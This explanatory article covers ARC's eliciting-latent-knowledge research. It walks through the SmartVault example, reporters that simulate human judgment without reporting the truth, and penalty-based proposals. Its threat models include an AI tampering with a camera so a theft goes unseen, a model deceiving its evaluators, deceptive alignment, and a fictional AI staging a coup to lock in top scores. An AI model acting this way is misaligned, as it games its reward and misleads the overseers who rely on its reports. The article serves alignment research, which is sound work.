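# Eliciting latent knowledge: from ARC's 2021 report to heuristic explanations

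## The problem: getting a model to say what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions truthfully according to what it knows, including questions whose answers humans cannot check. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC still refers readers to the report for its research agenda, which it now pursues through formal explanations of how neural networks behave.

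### Some terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train one, developers choose training examples and a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The finished network produces its outputs by whatever method gradient descent happened to find, and developers usually cannot describe that method.

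Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes on. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from those activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives the formula for a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations at one layer, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier of this kind on true and false statements. Using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, it predicted the truth of new, unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy. So the activations contain this information in a form that a simple classifier can read. The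 model may not use it, though, because activations can also carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A fact can be latent for one party but not for another. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable observable for someone who has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent for that person otherwise. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. Before then, astronomers had only inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In ELK, the knowledge to be elicited is latent for whoever asks the questions. The model may have better instruments, like Galle, or it may make better use of the same data. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams all its data, a camera feed and laser range measurements,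 to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone's AI may have a much better idea of the size and distance of nearby objects.

This has a direct consequence for training. Developers cannot reward a correct answer about something they have no way of observing.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the machinery, and so builds an AI system to do it.

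The core of the system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could perform, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault performs them. People watch predicted videos and judge whether they like the outcome, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences, and the vault executes one whose predicted video rates well.

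Under this arrangement the vault can use plans far too complicated for people to follow, because they need only judge the result. But the search will favour any plan whose video looks good, and some of those plans end with the diamond gone. The vault might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), written for general readers, gives the example of a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. The AI could be clever enough to stop any thief and still help this one, because good footage earns the reward.

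Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more sensors, such as cameras that watch each other, but they don't rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also think it is dangerous in itself to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

ARC's report proposes using information the predictor already has. Suppose it correctly predicts that, after some long sequence of actions, the camera will show a diamond that is no longer in the room. The predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. Humans can also easily understand that the diamond is gone. If they could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer "No", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

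### Two reporters with the same loss

To ask such questions, the developers add a second output to the predictor. The report calls this output the reporter. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question in human language, and outputs an answer. The reporter also needs training, which is difficult because the only available labels come from people.

The simplest strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so that humans can follow everything that happens from the video and the actions. Sometimes it tampers with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People label these scenes, the reporter learns to match their labels, and the developers hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people cannot follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and the most natural way for the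 reporter to answer may be to put that into words.

A reporter that does so is a direct translator: it translates what the predictor knows into human concepts. Another kind of reporter would fit the labels just as well. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a human would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this one the human simulator. Here is how the two would answer the question about the pedestal in three cases:

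| Case | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft visible | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Theft hidden by tampering | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | No |

Only the last case separates them, and it is the case that the training set cannot contain with a reliable label. The training loss of a reporter R is the average penalty over n labelled questions:

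L(R) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(R(xᵢ, qᵢ), hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a scene, qᵢ a question about it, hᵢ the human's label, and ℓ the penalty for differing from that label. The human simulator matches hᵢ because it predicts what the human would say. The direct translator matches it because, in an easy scene, the human's label is correct and agrees with the predictor's latent knowledge. Every term in the sum is therefore the same for both reporters, and their totals stay equal however many easy scenes are added.

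Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that people mislabel three scenes out of a thousand, and that each answer that doesn't match its label has a loss of one. The direct translator answers those three correctly and gets an average loss of 0.003, while the human simulator copies the errors and gets zero. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this complication aside and assume perfect labels, because error rates could probably be brought low enough and the problem is hard even without errors. With perfect labels, they say, it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

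Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. They replace the human with any mechanism that evaluates answers, and call an agent that predicts its verdicts an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that treats all equally capable agents alike may still produce one. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the data can't show whether the model has learned to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the two differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

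The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will work, but it leaves open the empirical question of how often training would go wrong. It also does not cover strategies that favour one kind of reporter based on something other than its answers, such as how it computes them.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

Translation would be easy if the predictor and its users had the same concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A difference between the two sets of concepts is called an ontology mismatch.

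The 2021 report represents the human's and the predictor's models of the world as Bayes nets, diagrams in which each node stands for some fact about the world and arrows show which facts depend on which. A human's net might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is at position (x, y, z). A direct translator would then have to search the positions for the diamond and check which of the human's descriptions covers that spot.

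In this example the rule is simple enough to write down. Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's internal structures do not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. Large language models already contain much computation that nobody can interpret. The harder the translation, the less reason there is to expect gradient descent to find it before it finds a simulation of human judgment. Friedl and colleagues assume in their proof that the developers and the AI share the same variables, which removes this difficulty. Their result therefore shows that the choice between the two reporters is a problem even when translation is trivial.

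### What counts as a solution

ARC's 2021 report starts from an ordinary model and its ordinary training, which it calls the unaligned benchmark. A solution must supply a modified model that produces the same outputs and can then answer a question in natural language. It must also include a training procedure that uses about as much computation as the original training. The trained model must run about as fast as the original and, when nobody asks it a question, do its task about as well. The report sets these conditions because developers under competitive pressure might not adopt an honest system that was much slower or weaker.

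The last condition is the most important. When the model gives an answer A, there must be no other answer A′ that it unambiguously knows to be better. This requires the model to be honest, not omniscient. Friedl and colleagues call an answer about a variable Y truthful if it gives Y's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. So a predictor that a thief has really deceived can honestly say that the diamond is safe.

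ARC also wants the solution to work in the worst case, so it must work for any way the predictor might plausibly think, even an unlikely one. ARC therefore tests strategies on paper. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails.

To win, a breaker has to show that the model knew better, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows". They offer a set of informal tests instead. If a case passes all of them, they take it as strong evidence that the model knew A′ was the better answer:

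- The question is plainly about something in the real world, such as whether a diamond is in a room, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
- A and A′ are very different answers.
- The thing in question has observable effects, which the human roughly understands.
- The model understands how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about diamonds and rooms, even in hypothetical cases.
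- The thing matters to the model's original task: had it been different, the best prediction would have been different too.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the thing, and the model achieves a lower loss because of it.
- In this particular case, and because of that same feature, the model's outputs do much better in the real world than they would in a world where A was the right answer.

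The hidden theft is meant to pass every test. ARC does not claim that the tests are necessary for knowledge, and it leaves the final verdict to human judgment. Relying on judgment is not much of a weakness as long as every known strategy fails in cases that nobody would dispute. It would become a serious one if a strategy succeeded in all the clear cases and only doubtful ones remained, though ARC would count reaching that point as significant progress.

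"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts itself to "narrow" questions, which already mean something to the person asking and have a clear answer. If someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, it is plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The model doesn't need to settle how many parts of a chair can be replaced before it becomes a different chair.

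### Why ARC put this problem first

The SmartVault rewards its AI for results that look good, a problem that isn't limited to vaults. The report illustrates it again with a deliberately silly story about Cakey, an AI that learns by baking cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to award tens for ever. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward signal that would stay safe even if a very capable system maximised it. Their rough plan was to let people, with AI assistance, draw on everything such a system had learned and score possible futures by mundane facts, such as whether the humans in them were really alive and safe. This required truthful answers about those facts, and they believed that ELK contained much of the plan's difficulty.

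They also saw a link to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other aims after deployment. There, too, two policies achieve the same training loss, and developers need a way to favour the honest one. The authors expected techniques that solved ELK to apply directly to this problem, but this was a conjecture, since no such techniques existed yet.

Others ARC spoke to were less worried. Some expected ELK to be easy in practice, even for very intelligent systems. Others thought developers could rely on weaker AIs, whose work people can break down and check, until those AIs helped find something better. According to the report, nobody was content to leave the problem unsolved if it turned out to be real.

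The three authors were optimistic in December 2021. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, and hoped that if they were no closer to a solution by then, they would at least clearly understand what made the problem so difficult. They were much less sure how far their work on ontology mismatch would take them, and thought it might represent 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%. They also disagreed about the odds of success. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

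## Testing strategies on paper, and why better data is not enough

Under ARC's builder-breaker method, a training strategy is rejected if there is even one believable case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a game, and one person can play both parts. In *My research methodology*, an essay from earlier in 2021, Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of an alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails.

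### One round of the game

A round has five steps. For the simplest strategy, training the reporter on easy scenes, they go like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. Here, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that world, which is the direct translator.
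4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may object that the case is implausible and ask for more detail. The case fails if the details contradict each other, or if it turns out that training would favour the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise the builder needs another strategy. ARC hopes to find a strategy that nobody can break despite trying hard, which would then be ready for experiments. Failing that, it would like to find a test case that defeats every known strategy and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

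In a test case, the breaker has to specify only how the predictor works internally and how the people who supply the labels answer questions. In the Bayes-net case, the predictor receives the first part of the video, v₁, and the actions, a, fixes those two nodes, and computes a probability distribution over all the others, P(z, v₂ | v₁, a). Here v₂ is the rest of the video and z is everything else in the predictor's model. If a robber is going to tamper with the camera, that must show up somewhere in z. The direct translator computes each node h of the human's net from z, using some function h = f(z). The human simulator ignores z and uses v₁, a and the predicted v₂ to compute P_H(h | v₁, a, v₂), which is what a human would conclude from the same evidence.

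ARC acknowledges that real networks are not tidy Bayes nets, but argues that they will probably reason in a similar way at least some of the time, and that it would be odd for a strategy to work on a messy predictor and fail on a simple one. ARC also tried other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them.

To win, the breaker must show that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. ARC's informal tests for this require that the model understand the question, that its answer be unambiguously wrong, and that it know the answer is wrong. The clearest sign of such knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

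The players rarely work out every detail. The builder usually starts with a rough idea that could lead to many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is hard, the builder adds detail, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal but could formalise it if asked. When they can't make a vague counterexample precise, they take it as a warning that they trusted their intuitions too much.

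### Four rounds on training data

Training on easy scenes fails because the human simulator matches every label. The natural fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the person watching.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider having a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the scene. Suppose a person looking for weaknesses in the camera's software could think of any of a hundred. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right whenever the predictor has detected the tampering.

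The breaker responds with a more thorough simulator. The operator's plan still came from a human understanding of the world, and the observer could have followed an explanation of it. So a bad reporter could check for all hundred weaknesses, find number 9 and match the operator's label. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to do it as well as it can. In the breaker's test case, it gets a training scene wrong only when the predictor has also missed the tampering, and then the direct translator gets it wrong too, so the two reporters again perform equally well in training. Their answers differ later, when the vault's AI attacks through something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

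If the trouble is that people don't know enough, AI could help them learn more. Researchers have proposed several ways to train assistants that would do this, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Loosely speaking, all of them break a task into smaller and smaller pieces until a human can check each piece directly. The report assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work, and that the assistants do science and describe their results honestly. With their help, an operator could tamper with the camera in ways that no unaided person would think of, and label those scenes correctly. A reporter that relies on ordinary human knowledge would then fail in training.

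This time the breaker answers that people may need much more computation than the predictor did to learn the same things. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge by adjusting parameters until the predictions improved, whereas people and their assistants have to acquire it through hypotheses, experiments and arguments that they understand. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version of it might take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK can use only a little more computation than the original training, so the assistants may have to stop before people have caught up with the predictor. The bad reporter in this case reasons with the best human-understandable model that can be reached within that limit. It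 matches every label but misses any tampering that depends on knowledge beyond that model.

The builder's last idea is to let people benefit from gradient descent directly, through a speculative method called imitative generalization. It considers possible changes to the human's model of the world, learns how a human would make predictions after adopting each change, and searches for the change that leads to the best predictions. Christiano's methodology essay adds that the new model should also look plausible to the human. One way to write the score of a change Z is

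S(Z) = log P(Z) + Σ log P_H(xᵢ | Z)

where P(Z) is how plausible the change looks beforehand, and P_H(xᵢ | Z) is the probability that a human who had adopted it would give to the observation xᵢ. If the search works, people get the best model that the available computation can find, and can use it to label scenes that defeat the previous reporter.

But the best model may not include the concept of a diamond. In the essay's version of the problem, the search finds a model that describes the world in terms of atoms, together with a rule for reading the video off them. Adding a statement F about which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond wouldn't improve the model's score. The model with F can't be more probable beforehand than the model without it, so the first term of the score stays the same or falls. The second term doesn't change, because the atoms already predict the video. The search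 can therefore leave F out, and people end up with a model that predicts the footage very well but that they can't use to tell whether the diamond is there.

Christiano then took the builder's side and asked whether this story was plausible. It wasn't plausible as first told, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself, so the AI would have to reason about some things at a higher level. But the same difficulty arose when he replaced the atoms with simpler concepts that were still alien to humans. He concluded that something like this could happen, though he admitted it was more exotic than his other failure stories.

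In every round, the breaker's reporter predicts the labels by modelling whoever produces them. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, treats this as a problem with training on feedback in general. But four failed strategies don't prove that every dataset must fail. The counterexample to AI-assisted science also depends on ARC's limit on computation, and would be much weaker if developers were willing to use far more computation on understanding than on the original training.

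### Ontology identification

At this point people have a model that makes excellent predictions, and they need to find their own concepts in it. Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They imagine aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the result into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of the code correspond to tables and people might take only a few years. Researchers could watch the simulation run, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it.

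But that hope doesn't provide a method. The authors want to explain how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model they might receive, even if nobody ever has time to carry out the whole procedure. Without that explanation, developers would be back to labelling examples and searching for a reporter that fits them, and the search might find a human simulator.

ARC calls this problem ontology identification. It is the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, so the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. The AI's model can be lower-level or higher-level than the human's. An AI might model the world in terms of vibrating strings where people think of particles, or it might make long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual believes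 or wants. Such an AI could still predict what individuals would say, so a reporter could simulate them without finding the correspondence.

An earlier version of the problem appears in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent has a utility function U that gives a value to every state in its old model O₀, and then it adopts a new model O₁. The paper proposes finding a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀, so that the agent can value a new state s as U(φ(s)). The map should depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. The paper looks for maps in both directions that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible, including its predictions about sensory data. In the SmartVault, a hidden theft and a safe diamond produce the same footage, so any solution would have to rely on the rest of the models' structure to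 distinguish them.

Even a full solution to ontology identification might leave much of ELK unsolved. Christiano and colleagues tentatively name learned optimization as the other main difficulty, since a predictor might contain processes that themselves learn or pursue their own goals. They had a rough plan for this but couldn't judge it until they understood ontology identification better, so they estimated that ontology identification represents anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. They also distrusted research that studies one problem by assuming the other is solved, because the hard part could be left out of both. They concluded that better data alone would not be enough to produce the reporter they wanted, and turned to regularizers, which penalise a reporter for features of its computation.

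### Why plan for the worst case?

A developer might reasonably ask why one far-fetched counterexample should count against a strategy that usually works. ARC's main answer is that a method that depends on people being able to outsmart an AI could work well up to roughly human level and then fail quickly, possibly with little warning and little time to develop something else.

The other reasons are practical. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is easier than describing how it will behave in general, and researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. In 2021, models were also too weak to show some of the failures that worried ARC. This last reason is now weaker, because researchers have since run experiments on whether honest answers to easy questions carry over to hard ones.

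In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris compares the approach to cryptography. People who design a cipher assume that someone intercepts every message. They know this is usually false, but a cipher that is secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. A reader adds in a comment that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than a realistic one, because it is nearly the simplest assumption possible.

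Shlegeris also points out that worst-case thinking can lead people to treat gradient descent as an adversary, and says he had been making a version of this mistake himself. A misaligned AI may search for weaknesses in whatever people do to control it, so closing off only some of its options achieves little. Gradient descent doesn't search for weaknesses, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might find. If half of those models are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half.

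Both situations arise in the SmartVault. When gradient descent selects a reporter, showing that a human simulator exists proves little, and developers would want to know how often training finds one. Once the reporter is in use, the vault searches for a plan that people will like, and that search will tend to find any plan on which the reporter is wrong. A reporter that is honest about nearly all plans could therefore still let the diamond be stolen. This is a reason to hold the reporter's answers to a very strict standard, but it doesn't show how likely training is to meet that standard.

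### Objections to working on paper

The bad cases may be rarer than the breaker assumes, because the structure of the world may lead different minds to the same concepts, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent can be sure its variables are a function of the other's if its own variables meet certain conditions. Roughly, such a variable must account for all the correlation between separate parts of the data, and each part must be enough to reveal it. For example, two long runs of tosses from the same coin are related only through the coin's bias, and either run is enough to estimate it. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately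 met.

Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that concepts converge in practice. People can communicate through language, which would be surprising if their concepts had little in common, and Wentworth and Lorell see a high degree of convergence between humans and AI systems and among AI systems. If this holds for concepts such as "diamond" and "room", ontology mismatch may be much milder than ARC feared. Christiano and colleagues allowed that large models might think mostly in human concepts, but also thought that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed people.

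The theorem does not remove the breaker's counterexample, though. It assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, while ELK is hardest when the AI predicts things that people cannot. It also guarantees only that a translation exists, so training could still find the human simulator if it gets the same loss.

Another objection is that the method leads researchers away from promising ideas. In the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the commenter TurnTrout argued that the method encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". TurnTrout gave the example of a model that has learned from ordinary data and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. At the start, the model probably doesn't represent its training process in any detail. If the first updates strengthen its concept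 of a diamond, it might never develop a motive based on the training process. A breaker would point out that the rewards also fit that motive, and people might then abandon basic reinforcement learning. TurnTrout would prefer to investigate, partly by experiment, which training conditions lead to which motive.

The essay's author replied that the rules already allow this. When the breaker exposes a doubtful assumption, the builder can defend it with an argument or test it. TurnTrout accepted the distinction and said the criticism applied to the method as people usually practised it. The two still disagreed about experiments. The author doubted that anyone could confidently extrapolate from present systems to much more capable ones, and compared this to judging the landscape beyond a hill from the near side.

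Many machine-learning researchers had a simpler complaint, that theoretical work on alignment gets too little feedback from reality. ARC shared much of this concern, but answered that the game supplies its own feedback, because ARC uses only strategies and counterexamples that it believes it could make precise, and counts being unable to do so as a failure. This protects against confused arguments, but doesn't show whether a counterexample describes anything that happens in real networks.

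Christiano acknowledged those limits. He saw about a 50% chance that theory would yield no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. Even if theory produced a very good algorithm, he expected applying it to take orders of magnitude more work than developing it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, asked how to tell when a failure story is good enough to justify a new algorithm. Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. Because that bar is low, ARC will reject some strategies that would have worked in practice.

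Ben Pace, who reviewed *My research methodology*, thought that people should have to read it before the ELK report. He learned from it which parts of Christiano's work were technical and which were judgment calls, including, in his view, the standard for a plausible failure story. He was not sure that he accepted even the first step, using AI assistants to help with oversight, but he found the approach interesting.

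*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* says the ELK report's main contribution was to write the method down explicitly. The essay treats the game as cooperative, with the builder trying not to miss good plans and the breaker trying not to let bad ones through. A good counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. A fiddly technical objection is encouraging because it suggests that the breaker found nothing wrong with the basic idea.

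The essay also describes a version of the game that doesn't assume the worst case. If a plan needs at least one of several coin tosses to come up heads, the breaker can object that they might all come up tails. With ten tosses the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high when the stakes are extreme. With billions of tosses the builder can ignore that possibility. To apply this version to ELK, researchers would need to estimate how often training produces a human simulator, and they can't get that estimate from a counterexample on paper.

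ARC itself has kept to the stricter version. It still describes its approach as builder-breaker in its 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, and makes worst-case assumptions wherever a method's success depends on unknown facts about future systems. It also runs experiments, but mainly to generate and probe theoretical ideas.

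## Penalties meant to favour the honest reporter

On easy scenes with correct labels, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, but they compute them differently. A penalty on some feature of the computation could therefore decide which of them training finds. Training would then minimise the sum

J(R) = L(R) + λ Ω(R)

where L(R) is the average loss of reporter R on the labelled questions, Ω(R) is the penalty, and λ is a positive number that sets its strength. If the labels are perfect, L is zero for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues assume that training will then find whichever has the smaller penalty.

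A large enough difference in the penalty would also make up for a few wrong labels. If three labels in a thousand are wrong, the direct translator's loss is 0.003 higher than the human simulator's before the penalty is added. With λ at 0.1, the value in the ELK report's sample code, the translator still has the lower total loss if its penalty is more than 0.03 below the simulator's.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a public contest in early 2022, a solution probably needs a term in the loss that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues, whose theorem doesn't cover such terms, suggest the related idea of using methods for reading a model's internals to give it feedback in training, which they leave for future work. The ELK report considers five penalties, and for each one the breaker found a case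 in which it might favour the wrong reporter.

### Shorter reporters

A human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate to one another. A direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. That seems shorter, so the first idea is to penalise complex reporters. The sample code does this by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters. Developers could get a similar effect by stopping training early. ARC expects essentially every penalty of this kind to fail in the same way.

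Another option is to train a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need the whole human model to answer well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

The trouble is that the simulator's length depends only on the human's model, while the translator's length can grow with the complexity of the predictor's model. Suppose the predictor models low-level physics and the translator uses that model to count the people in a room. The translator may be fairly short if the predictor models rigid bodies, but it gets progressively longer if the predictor models molecules, atoms or fields.

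Suppose the human simulator has a fixed length H of 10 million bits, and the direct translator needs 1 million bits plus 3 bits for every node in the predictor's model. With n nodes, the direct translator's length is D(n) = 1,000,000 + 3n. The two lengths are equal when n = (10,000,000 − 1,000,000)/3, or 3 million nodes. The penalty favours the direct translator below that size and the human simulator above it.

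| Nodes in the predictor's model | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 million | 10 million | Direct translator |
| 3 million | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| 30 million | 91 million | 10 million | Human simulator |

Asking a narrower question only postpones the problem. If narrowing the question makes both parts of the translator's length ten times smaller and leaves the simulator's length unchanged, the two lengths are equal at 33 million nodes. Increasing λ doesn't help either, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

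A penalty on length would still favour the translator if the translator's length stopped growing before it reached the simulator's. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on that length, though they admit that the growth in their physics example would have to stop eventually, because the physical world has finite complexity. They rely more on the point that existing neural networks already look complicated enough to need a long translator.

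### Cells and gliders

An appendix to the ELK report makes the counterexample more precise with the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead.

The predictor in this example applies the rules to individual cells. It discards possible histories of the grid that contradict the observations and uses the rest to predict what comes next. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects. One kind of object has a size of four and stays still. Another has a size of five and moves diagonally, which is their description of a glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels across the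 grid. When they can't tell what is going on in a region, they call it "active" or "stable".

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain place x contains a glider at time t. The two reporters compute

Direct translator: Σ P(c) · [c has the glider's cells at x and t]

Human simulator: Σ P(c) · P_H(glider at x and t | counts in c)

Both sums run over the histories c to which the predictor still assigns a nonzero probability, P(c). The square bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise. P_H is the probability a human would assign after seeing only the counts.

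For a glider, the translator has to store a pattern of five live cells. But the humans' familiar objects might have millions of cells each, and the translator's length would grow in proportion to the size of the pattern it stores. The humans' own rules, such as "this kind moves diagonally", would grow more slowly. For large enough objects, translation would therefore be longer than simulation, even though three short rules govern the whole world.

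These growth rates are assumptions. For instance, a large pattern may contain repetitions that shorten its description. The example shows that simple laws can go together with difficult translation, which is enough for a breaker, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### Faster answers, from earlier in the computation

The second penalty is on the time a reporter takes to answer. The human simulator has to do inference in the human's entire model even for a simple question, whereas the direct translator might look up the answer. Developers would calculate this time from the reporter's design rather than measure it, because gradient descent requires a differentiable quantity.

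A very large predictor is a problem here too. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell in the pattern, so larger objects take longer to recognise. If a predictor's model has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may involve many of them.

But the translator has an advantage in speed, though not in length. Inference can be extremely hard. For example, nobody can feasibly recover a well-encrypted message from the encrypted text alone. The simulator is therefore limited to the best inference it can make in the time available, and more time would improve its answers. The translator can reuse results from the predictor, which has already done a great deal of inference in its own model. A larger predictor may provide more results to reuse, so this advantage could last as models grow.

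The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. If a question depends on an encrypted message, both reporters could fail to answer it, and then neither has an advantage. Developers would need questions that the predictor has already answered and the simulator can't answer without a lot of computation, and people would still have to know the right answers to label them. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might construct such a dataset, and found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

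Penalising time alone would be unwise, because the quickest way to answer the training questions is to memorise the answers. Developers would have to penalise length as well, which would again put a long translator at a disadvantage. The authors' practical advice is to try different balances between speed and complexity.

The reporter can read any of the predictor's activations, but the third penalty counts all the computation used to produce the ones it reads. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can use facts about the diamond that the predictor computes earlier. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the computation itself.

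Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute 3, and the screen rips in minute 8. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer "No" once the predictor reaches minute 3. The human simulator has to wait for minute 8, because it isn't clear until then that people will notice the theft.

A more careful thief reverses the order by tampering with the camera in minute 2 so that it will always show a safe diamond. Whether the theft goes ahead depends on events up to minute 6. By minute 2 it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it will be. The reporter that uses the least computation therefore answers "Yes" as soon as it finds a good argument that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* people will think so. On the training scenes people are always right, so this shortcut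 never gives a wrong answer and sometimes saves computation. After training, it also answers "Yes" when a theft fools people, which is the case the developers want to know about.

Contestants for ARC's prize later proposed other ways to limit which activations a reporter uses. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that versions that let the reporter choose its activations as it goes along fail for almost the same reason.

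### Fitting only one predictor

Christiano and colleagues compare the direct translator to a dictionary. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, the translator might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes in the predictor's model are equal. If someone changed what those nodes represent, its answers would become gibberish. The human simulator reads only the parts of the model that represent the video, so it would give sensible answers with many different predictors.

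The fourth penalty uses this difference. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with, where "works well" means that its answers look plausible to a human who sees the predicted video. Since nobody can count all possible predictors, the proposed algorithm looks for a simpler predictor that would suit the reporter equally well:

Ω(R) = C(M) − C(M′) + |R|

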